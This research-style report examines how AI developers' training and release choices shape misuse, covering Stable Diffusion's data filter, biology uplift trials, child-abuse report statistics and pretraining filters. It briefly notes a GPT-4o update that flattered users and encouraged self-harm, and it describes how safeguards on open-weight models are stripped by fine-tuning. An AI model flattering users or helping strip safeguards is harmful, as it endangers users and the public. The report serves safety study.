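# How Much AI Misuse Depends on Choices Made in Training

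## How a training decision can lead to misuse

Stable Diffusion is a family of programs that generate pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI released the first versions in August 2022 and version 2.0 that November. The first versions were trained on pictures from the open web, including pornography. For version 2.0, the company filtered adult content out of the training pictures, according to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared what people had made with each and found that makers of sexual images had adopted the first versions but almost entirely passed over 2.0. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the component that interprets the written description, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. But the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed the change in adult content to the cleaner training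 data, as Fortune (2022) reported.

The contrast raises two questions that apply to more than image models. How much does what people do with an AI model depend on decisions its developer made before anyone used it? And if some harm results from those decisions, how much of it is the developer responsible for?

Misuse here means a person's use of a model to cause harm that the developer did not intend, such as fraud or work on weapons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misuse as deliberate harmful use against the developer's wishes, while *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) requires only that the user intends a harmful outcome. Under Google DeepMind's definition, a harmful use that the developer willingly allows is not misuse. Whether the developer intended the harm is a safer test, because a company can allow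 a use without intending the harm that results.

None of these definitions covers accidents, such as a chatbot giving a patient wrong advice. Anderljung and Hazell call the word "misuse" contentious and political, because people disagree about what counts as harm. For example, a sexual image of a consenting adult may harm nobody, but the same image of a colleague who never agreed to it is abuse, usually called non-consensual intimate imagery.

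### How a developer makes a model

A modern AI model is, in practical terms, a very long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains where they come from. The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. During training, the network processes many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Everything the model learns is stored in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them and a computer big enough to run them has the model.

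Before training starts, the developer collects and cleans data. Cleaning includes deleting duplicates and can include data filtering, which means removing material so that the model does not learn from it. The model then gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long phase in which it works through billions or trillions of examples. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

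The developer then shapes the model's behaviour in post-training by giving it examples of good answers and rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer. This stage includes refusal training, in which the model is trained to decline harmful requests.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as X-ray images for a medical firm. (Developers also use the word for parts of their own post-training.) Fine-tuning matters for misuse because outsiders can do it too. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which rules out nearly everyone, but *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warned that small teams with access to the weights can remove a finished model's safeguards cheaply.

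### A service or a download

Most people use a model through an app, which sends what they type to a model running on the company's computers. Programmers can use the same model from their own software through an interface called an API. Some companies also sell fine-tuning, where the customer supplies the examples and the company does the training. In all these cases the company keeps the weights, and the model is called closed.

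A model has open weights when anyone can download them. People often call such models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers of these models don't release the training code or data.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because it can withdraw its own copy but not the copies people have downloaded to their own machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people download gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

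Openness also has benefits. Researchers can examine an open model directly, a hospital can run one without sending patient records to an outside company, and groups with little money can adapt one to a language that large developers neglect.

### From the training run to the harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, a user does something harmful with it, an initial harm results, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Their example is a criminal who has a model write spear phishing messages, which are emails written to trick one particular person. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into a company's files. If the company makes arms and the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, the wider impact may include deaths.

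This scheme suits its purpose of finding places late in the sequence where society can defend itself. Tracing a harm back to a training decision requires dividing the early steps more finely, because several parties act there.

The process starts with data and training, which produce a model's capabilities, or what it can do if someone presses it, and its tendencies, or what it does by default. A model may decline to discuss poisons and still be able to explain all the chemistry involved.

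How a model is released determines who can use it and who can alter it. When it runs as a service, the deployer (whoever offers the model to users) can screen requests, check answers, watch accounts for signs of abuse and close them. For example, OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and says it blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, checked the finished images and suspended suspicious users.

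Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai let people download public weights, both the developer's originals and versions that others have modified. Kamachee and colleagues describe a loop in which someone downloads a model, fine-tunes it for a special purpose and uploads the result, which someone else then modifies again. Other people build apps on these variants for customers with no technical skill. The model behind a given deepfake may therefore have been modified several times since the developer trained it.

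A user attempts something harmful only at this point. The attempt may fail because the model refuses, a filter blocks the answer, or the answer is no good. Even if the model gives a usable answer, the attempt may fail later, so counting a model's harmful answers doesn't measure how much harm results. A phishing email still has to get past the mail scanner and fool its reader. Anderljung and Hazell note that a toxin designed by an AI system still requires physical ingredients and someone able to make it.

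One company can hold several of the roles of developer, deployer, hosting platform and user, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes of AI supply chains generally. For instance, xAI both trains the Grok models and offers them to the public. A role can also go unfilled, as when a hobbyist runs a downloaded model at home and there is no deployer.

Sources use these labels differently, which can mislead anyone who compares their figures. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes "providers" from "deployers" and does not count a person who uses AI privately as a deployer. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, follow the Act, but they point out that the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, in at least one case lists the hackers who exploited a Meta system as deployers alongside Meta.

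According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use the models, users know their own purposes but may not know the limitations, and nobody controls the whole chain. The users it describes are ordinary ones, who would gladly tell a developer more if that made the product safer, but someone planning misuse has good reason to hide it.

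### Where the four decisions act

Data filtering limits a model's capabilities from the start of training. A model that has had no sexual images to learn from will be bad at producing them, no matter who asks or how. Someone with the weights can add the ability by fine-tuning, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will always work. But that person must first gather examples and train the model on them, and many people will not.

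Refusal training changes how a model tends to respond to harmful requests but does not remove its ability to help with them. It takes effect when a user makes a request, and it works only to the extent that the model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Tamper resistance is harder to classify because the developer builds it in during training, but it makes no difference until somebody tries to alter the model. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity to undo a safeguard, and harmful fine-tuning is the most common form. Casper and colleagues say that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. The practical aim is to make tampering require substantial resources.

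All of these measures can also hinder legitimate users. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to bioterrorists, but also to students and to scientists who work on disease. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and worry about interventions that reduce use more than misuse.

The fourth decision, whether to publish the weights, is made at release rather than in training, but it determines how well the others prevent misuse. When a model is available only as a service, even imperfect refusal training can prevent a good deal of misuse, because the deployer's filters and account checks back it up and outsiders cannot access the weights. Tamper resistance adds little in that case, unless the company sells fine-tuning. Once the weights are published, users can switch off any filter that sits outside the model, and Anderljung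 and Hazell report that this took trivial effort with early versions of Stable Diffusion. Nobody can monitor requests centrally or close an account. Refusals still deter people who use the model as released, but for anyone willing to modify it, the remaining obstacles are the gaps in the model's knowledge and the resources needed to fill them.

### The user's act or the developer's design

Arguments about responsibility often start from the intuition that misuse is the user's act. In early January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent. An account on the social network X said that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen for bad writing, according to VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users*. Musk replied that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This did not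 settle the matter, and Lawfare reported that some of the fiercest objections came from Indonesia, Malaysia and the United Kingdom.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model, in places such as mail scanners. A phishing email, they argue, is just an email that might mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model can't access. So the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. Disinformation works similarly, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context later.

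This seems right for phishing, but how far it extends depends on how closely the harmful use resembles harmless ones. The authors allow for exceptions. They regard sexual material involving children as wrong in any context, so a model should refuse to make it. They originally included non-consensual intimate imagery too, but withdrew it when a reader objected that a model cannot know whether the person depicted has consented. They still think it is worthwhile for a model to refuse all nudity, because that loses far less than refusing all email. They also write that, morally, developers should bear some of the costs of harmful use, just as they take the profits from beneficial use.

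The opposing view is that design shapes misuse in predictable ways. A developer cannot know which users will do harm, but it can foresee that some of its many users will misuse the tool in ways its design makes easy. Soon after Stable Diffusion appeared, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued that the precautions at both Stability AI and OpenAI had foreseeably failed. They held that both companies shared responsibility for the resulting harms, although OpenAI had offered its own generator only through a hosted service.

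Kamachee and colleagues make a narrower claim about video generators. They argue that developers "foreseeably contribute" to harm they could have reduced when they train a realistic generator without effective filtering, leave out sufficient post-training safeguards and then publish the weights. The claim concerns these three choices together, and they expressly deny that it implies open-weight models are harmful on balance.

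One objection is that careful developers achieve little while careless ones exist, because a misuser who meets an obstacle can switch to another model. Researchers call this displacement. Kamachee and colleagues respond that many people who make non-consensual imagery are minors with little skill, and a modest obstacle may stop them. They also cite research finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though determined users could still find the material. The comparison offers some support, but someone who wants to hurt a particular person may try harder than someone who wants a free film.

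A user can be wholly to blame for a deepfake even if the developer's choice of training data affects how many deepfakes are made. People disagree more sharply about remedies, including whether to put effort into the model or into defences around it, and whether a developer should pay for harm done by a user.

People expressed both intuitions in the dispute that followed the release of Stable Diffusion 2.0. The Decoder quoted a moderator of the Unstable Diffusion community, who complained that "An artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything". Mostaque replied that no critic had given a comprehensible reason for publishing a model that included both sexual content and images of children. He also said that people could fine-tune the new model on adult material if they wished. If so, the filter prevented misuse only by people who would not bother to fine-tune the new model or go back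 to the old one.

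## Measuring misuse and the effect of a single decision

To measure what the filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0 achieved, researchers would need to know how many sexual images people would have made if Stability AI had released the same model in the same month, with the new text encoder but without the filter. Because that model does not exist, they can only estimate the number.

The effect of a training decision is the difference between the misuse that occurs and the misuse that would have occurred if only that decision had been different. If M(d) is the amount of misuse that occurs when the developer makes choice d, then the effect of filtering is M(filter) minus M(no filter), which is negative if filtering reduces misuse. M counts all misuse, including misuse of other companies' models, to account for displacement.

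M also needs a unit. "Misuse fell" can mean misuse per request, per user, per month or per modified copy of the model, and these can move in opposite directions. If the number of users doubles while misuse per user falls by a quarter, misuse per month rises by half.

Only one of the two values of M occurs, so nobody can observe the effect directly, however good the records are. Researchers have to use some comparison in place of the missing value.

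### What different comparisons can recover

The cleanest substitute is a controlled training run, in which a developer trains two models that differ in only one respect and gives both the same tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied an open-weight model, includes such a comparison. The company kept its safety training data and method fixed and increased the size of the model being trained from 100 billion to 501 billion weights. The larger model refused 48.7 percent fewer harmless requests but handled harmful requests 3.1 percent worse.

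Since only the size changed, size is very probably the cause. But the experiment measured a model's responses to a list of test prompts and involved no actual misusers. Training a model twice is also expensive, so researchers usually run such experiments, including most attempts to filter hazardous text out of pretraining data, on models much smaller than the leading ones.

A before-and-after comparison can follow real users through a change, which no training run can do, but other things change at the same time. Amazon had a similar problem when it tested an unreleased model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, found that the model helped people write better plans for a radiological attack. Amazon then added training data to address this and also updated its separate content moderation system.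 On a second test, the model no longer exceeded the company's thresholds. The two changes together evidently worked, but the result doesn't show how much the training contributed.

Researchers can also compare different models over the same period, as Kamachee and colleagues do when they count sexual content made with rival video generators. News, laws and public interest are then the same for every model, but the models still differ in quality, age, ease of use and the hardware they need. Kamachee and colleagues account for popularity by comparing each model's share of sexual content with its share of other content. Even so, one generator might attract people who want sexual videos because it renders human bodies well, for reasons unrelated to any filter.

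In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model. If people choose for themselves, the most motivated people may choose the model, and they would have done better anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that random assignment removes this problem, provided that people in the comparison group do not secretly use AI and the model does not change during the trial. However, researchers randomise access to a model. To isolate the effect of a training decision, they would have to give one group a filtered model and another group an otherwise identical unfiltered model, and the main biology trials described below did not do this.

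### Measures, from the model to the victim

Researchers have at least six ways of measuring misuse or something that might lead to it, and some measure things closer to actual harm than others.

Knowledge benchmarks are the measure furthest from actual misuse. They are sets of questions with known answers, and they usually cover dangerous topics only by proxy. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical laboratory problems but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Reflection AI reports that its Beam model answered 52 percent of the text questions correctly, compared with 21.1 percent for human experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, Beam scored 61 percent, and all 13 open models the company tested beat the expert reference score of 31 percent.

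Such tests take few resources to run and are repeatable, and they suit data filtering well because filtering is supposed to remove knowledge. A high score does not show that an untrained person could get that knowledge from the model or use it. A low score may also reflect unwillingness to answer rather than lack of knowledge. On both of these tests, Reflection AI marked every response without the correct answer as wrong, so a model that refused to answer would score the same as one that didn't know.

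A harmful-response rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. The company reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of these requests, so its harmful-response rate is about 11 percent. Beam also complies with 81.5 percent of harmless requests. This second figure matters because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests.

The rate is measured per test request, but a person can ask more than once. If every attempt had an independent 11 percent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried ten times would get at least one about 69 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but a low rate per request can mean a high rate per determined user. The rate also doesn't measure whether the answer would work.

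Recovery after tampering can be measured by the amount of data, computing power or money someone needs to undo a safeguard. This measure is a step closer to harm because it describes an obstacle that a real misuser would face. It doesn't show how many people would spend those resources, but often only one has to, since that person can upload the altered model for everyone else.

Human uplift trials measure how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Not all organisations use "uplift" in this sense. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, that Britain's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. Two figures for "uplift" may therefore not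 be comparable.

Counts of misuse content, such as sexual deepfakes found online, are the first measure on this list that reflects what misusers did. They omit content that was kept private or never found. They also often rely on a proxy. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's use for sexual content in general indicates its use for non-consensual imagery. This is plausible, but it could be wrong if people who make non-consensual imagery prefer different tools from people who make other sexual content.

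Incident and police reports are the measure closest to actual harm, because somebody noticed something and thought it bad enough to report. They miss victims who never find out or never come forward, and they seldom identify which model was used.

Measures closer to real harm tend to be harder to connect to a training decision. A researcher who runs a benchmark on two models that differ in a single decision can learn a good deal about that decision but little about harm. A police file concerns a real victim but may contain nothing about the model's training. Evidence that a decision affects misuse usually has to combine several of these measures, and each link between them needs its own support.

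For the most serious harms, the last two measures are nearly useless. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has thought of. A count covers only the ones that have happened. If the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic were 2 percent a year, there would be about a 94 percent chance of three years passing without one, so a clean record over that time would be weak evidence that the risk is low. This is why the debate about biological weapons depends so heavily on benchmarks and trials.

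### Uplift trials in biology

Two studies from February 2026 gave very different impressions of how much AI helps beginners in biology. The beginners worked at a computer in one study and in a laboratory in the other.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several leading models from 2025, and the others had the internet without AI. Accuracy was about 5 percent without models and just over 17 percent with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure, 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio.

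On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI models averaged 27.7 percent, novices without them averaged 5.1 percent, and experts without AI averaged 22.2 percent. Novices with models also beat experts on the human pathogen test, by 41.3 percent to 31 percent, but not on a test of general molecular biology. Models brought no gain on a long virology design problem, where people with them scored 53.4 percent and people without them scored 58.2 percent, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for that problem, and they suspect this removed the part of the work where a model would have helped most.

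The study was only partly randomised. It randomly assigned each of 47 participants with technical backgrounds to do the coding and design tasks with or without models. The other ten participants, who had backgrounds such as English and philosophy, did the question-and-answer tests, which make up six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without models. This controls for differences in ability because each person is compared with themselves, but ten people is a small sample to generalise from.

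The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 percent, while novices using them scored 25.3 percent. More experienced users might therefore gain more than these participants did.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on this question. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

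The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five people without models (6.6 percent). On the individual tasks, no difference was statistically significant in the full group. The difference in growing cells was closest to significance, with 68.8 percent of people succeeding with models and 55.3 percent without. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, that difference was larger and statistically significant, at 79.7 percent against 62.5 percent.

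This result does not prove that the models were no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. Since hardly anyone in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models got further along at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It put the typical gain at 1.42 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with no help or moderate help, but it counts against a very large effect from the models of that summer, which were a good deal weaker than later ones.

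Help that matters a lot at a desk matters little in a laboratory, perhaps partly because beginners there mostly lack skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the premise that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation, since watching someone handle cells probably teaches more than reading about it. The models also frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice could not easily spot these mistakes.

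In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues had 527 people with limited scientific training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either a model or an ordinary search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. The researchers balanced the groups for experience with language models. In biology, where the groups had 45, 45 and 49 members, the model made no material difference. Yet the experts rated the model's instruction as at least equal to an expert's in 19 percent of the biological cases. Testing only the model's output would therefore have suggested a risk that the comparison between people did not show.

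However, the rule for "material" uplift was strict. On at least one measure, the model had to improve both plans written from scratch and plans that people had already drafted, by a statistically significant margin and by at least a tenth of the scale. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

All three studies recruited people with little training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with a basic university education in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, the trials have focused on people who benefit less than those with that basic education.

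Uplift trials provide only indirect evidence about training decisions. If a model does not help people at a task, removing its knowledge of that task cannot reduce their success, so the measured uplift is a rough upper limit on how much a data filter could reduce it. This limit applies only to the people and tasks in the trial. It is also probably too high for any one company's filter, because the comparison groups had no AI, whereas a real person who found one model unhelpful could use another.

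Refusal training is even harder to assess from these trials. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers switched off. Zhang and colleagues left ordinary safeguards in place and report that 89.6 percent of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming them. That figure may include people who never encountered a refusal, so it doesn't show that nine in ten overcame one. A benchmark that leaves out explicitly hazardous material is unlikely to prompt many refusals.

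### How reporting distorts the counts

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and technology companies. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Taken at face value, this is a three-hundredfold increase in two years. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page breaks down the 2025 figure in rounded numbers.

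| Kind of report, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division: no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Other reports of abuse material found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and typed instructions | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, without typed instructions | 145,000+ |
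| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| Role of AI unclear | 133,000+ |

The Amazon reports came from scans of training data, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The company was looking for abuse material to remove before training. Amazon said it was not aware of any case in which its models had generated such material, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. So about three quarters of the year's "AI-related" reports came from a safety measure. A developer adds to this count only if it checks its data.

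In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Riana Pfefferkorn traces months of public confusion about the figures to a single checkbox on the reporting form, labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for newly generated images, typed requests, uploads of old material and material found in training data. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The New York Times reported a flood of AI-generated images. Amazon later told Bloomberg that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. It also said it had set its scanner to be over-inclusive, which produced a high percentage of false positives. Many of the files may therefore not have shown abuse.

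NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was working on a more detailed form but depended on what companies chose to enter. Amazon had not even supplied the files in question. Fallon McNulty, who directs the CyberTipline, called Amazon's volume "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

The earlier rise is somewhat suspect too. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If it ticked the same box on all of them, they would make up nearly half of that year's 67,000 reports.

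The number of reports is still large without Amazon's. NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports that involved offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI abuse material. That equals the sum of three rows in the table, and four fifths of it comes from the row where users typed no instructions. Another 133,000 reports lack the detail to show what AI had to do with them. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) puts that group at more than 200,000, so its size is uncertain too.

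Companies also fail to label most of the AI-generated files they report, even though they tick the checkbox on some reports that have nothing to do with generation. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted the reports had labelled only about 11,000.

Changes in the law also affect how many reports are made. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323 percent in 2025, and NCMEC attributes the rise to a 2024 act of Congress that required companies to report the crime. The crime itself may or may not have become more common. Anyone who used CyberTipline totals to judge a model released that year would likewise struggle to tell whether a rise came from the model or from the new reporting requirement.

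A count by trained analysts does not rely on the checkbox. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025 (IWF, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) puts the counts at 6,310 and 4,512, respectively. This is better evidence of growth than the CyberTipline total, but the count still depends on how many analysts there are and where they look, and it does not identify which model produced the images.

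Developers also publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have caught on their own services. Bengio and colleagues draw on such analyses for evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Threat reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens. Developers can see the conversations, so they can also describe how the misuser worked and when the model refused or helped.

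AI companies' threat reports are poor evidence of how often misuse happens. A report covers only the cases that the company detected and decided to publish, and a company that hires more investigators will find more cases. Nobody knows the total number of misusers, so nobody can calculate a rate from these cases. Companies also don't usually learn whether the people they banned gave up, succeeded elsewhere or would have managed without AI.

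The reports also don't cover downloaded models, because a developer has no logs from other people's computers. If one company publishes twenty cases from its closed service and another publishes none about its open-weight model, the difference doesn't show which model people misuse more. For the same reason, Bengio and colleagues can describe the harms from AI-generated content as well documented while finding only limited systematic data on their prevalence and severity.

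### When misusers try another model

Even if a developer solved all these measurement problems for one model and knew exactly how many people succeeded in misusing it, the developer still couldn't work out the effect of a filter, because some of the people the filter stops will go elsewhere. An invented example shows how much this can matter.

A thousand people set out to misuse model A. Without a filter, 400 of them (40 percent) succeed. Of the 600 who fail, 360 (60 percent) try model B, and 108 of those (30 percent) succeed. In total, 508 people succeed.

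Now the developer of model A filters its training data, and the success rate on A drops to 10 percent, so 100 people succeed there. Of the 900 who fail, 540 try model B and 162 of them succeed, which brings the total to 262.

The filter reduces successes by 246, from 508 to 262. Looking only at model A would suggest a reduction of 300, because it would miss the 54 successes that moved to model B. In general, the true reduction equals the reduction seen on model A times one minus the chance that a blocked person switches and then succeeds. Here that chance is 0.6 times 0.3, or 0.18, so 82 percent of the apparent reduction is real. If everybody switched and model B worked 90 percent of the time, the true reduction would be only 30.

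The example assumes that the same thousand people try with or without a filter, that they all start with model A, and that nobody moves to a third model or fine-tunes A. It also assumes that model B stays the same, and that everyone who fails on A is equally likely to switch and equally likely to succeed on B. It treats every success as equally harmful and leaves out the value of delay.

The assumption about equal success is probably the weakest. The 300 people whom the filter stops would otherwise have succeeded, so they are likely to be more skilled or more persistent than the 600 who would have failed anyway. If half of those who switch to model B succeed, instead of 30 percent, they add 90 successes, and the true reduction falls from 246 to 210. Other assumptions make the estimate too low, because some people may hear that model A has become useless for their purpose and never start.

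The effect also depends on what other developers do. Reflection AI judged the risk of releasing Beam relative to comparable open-weight models, which in effect treats model B as fixed. But suppose B's developer could choose to cut the success rate on its own model from 30 to 10 percent. If only that developer did so, total successes would fall from 508 to 436, a reduction of 72. If both developers filtered, the total would fall to 154, a reduction of 354. Their separate effects, 246 and 72, add up to only 318. The remaining 36 successes disappear only when both companies act, so it is hard to assign them to either one.

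## Filtering hazardous text from language-model training data

The text that developers collect to train language models includes some that could help a person make a weapon, and the simplest precaution is to delete it before training. Since August 2025, several research teams have tested this by training models that differ only in whether the data was filtered. The tests measure how filtering affects a model's capability, mostly using exam questions, but not how much misuse it prevents.

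### From keyword list to retrained model

The developer first chooses a target domain, which is the knowledge the model should not learn, such as the biology relevant to weapons. The knowledge it should keep is the retained domain. The developer then lists terms typical of the target domain, and a program searches every training document for them. Most documents contain few or none of the terms and go straight into the training set.

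A classifier, which is a much smaller AI model trained on examples labelled hazardous or harmless, then scores each remaining document. The developer deletes every document that scores above a chosen threshold, usually adds other text to replace what was deleted, and trains the language model from scratch on the result. Developers cannot apply such a filter to a finished model.

The keyword search comes first because it takes far less computation than running a classifier on the whole training set, which can hold hundreds of millions of documents. But a list of disease names will flag a hospital leaflet as well as a weapons manual. Some developers skip the classifier and delete everything the keywords flag, which removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text.

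Lowering the classifier's threshold for flagging documents removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a collection of a million are hazardous. At a high threshold, the classifier catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The developer deletes 900 hazardous documents and 9,990 harmless ones, and 100 hazardous documents remain. At a lower threshold, the classifier might catch 99 percent and wrongly flag 5 percent. Only 10 hazardous documents would then remain, but the developer would have deleted 49,950 harmless ones.

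When hazardous text is this rare, nearly everything a filter removes is harmless. At the high threshold, it removes about 11 harmless documents for each hazardous one. To catch the next 90 hazardous documents, it has to remove another 444 harmless ones for each. The harmless documents it removes are the ones that most resemble hazardous text, such as papers on vaccines, so researchers test a filtered model's knowledge of ordinary biology as well as its general knowledge.

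Casper and colleagues point out that developers may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start the run again. The many languages of the web also make filtering harder, since an English keyword list won't catch a hazardous document in Portuguese.

### Keeping weapons-related biology out of a model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test published so far. Most of the researchers work at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab, or at the British government's AI Security Institute. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and the same design, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The last 50 billion tokens came in a phase called annealing or mid-training, when developers switch to better and more specialised text.

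The keyword list came from 24,453 documents that another group had collected as a harmless stand-in for weapons-related biology. A language model extracted typical terms from them, and the filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. It flagged 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36 percent in annealing. The strong version of the filter deleted every flagged document. A weaker version passed the flagged annealing documents to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them, and deleted the rest, 4.96 percent of all annealing documents.

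The researchers estimate that filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model. The classifier used 0.83 percent, and the strong filter didn't need it because it relied on keywords alone. The loss of useful text was a larger drawback. The team deliberately deleted too much rather than too little, and Casper and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, concede that the filter removed many harmless documents.

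The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology exam whose content is harmless but close to what a weapon maker would need to know. A test-taker can score 46 percent by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 percent by guessing at random. To reduce such shortcuts, the researchers removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to each answer separately.

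The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder version. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though a method that suppresses knowledge after training lowered scores further. The researchers saw no overall loss of performance on non-biology tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

The filter's main advantage was resistance to tampering. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the stand-in documents for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models relearned some of the material but still scored well below the unfiltered one. In earlier studies, safeguards added after training had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Such safeguards can also be undone by accident. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression method, but left the filtered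 models knowing no more about the target domain than before. This difference makes sense if suppression hides knowledge that is still in the weights, because a filtered model has no hidden knowledge to recover and must be taught the material.

The attack was small in absolute terms, as the researchers admit. It used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. The models were also weak by the standards of the time. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on the original exam, and did not train any of the models to hold a conversation.

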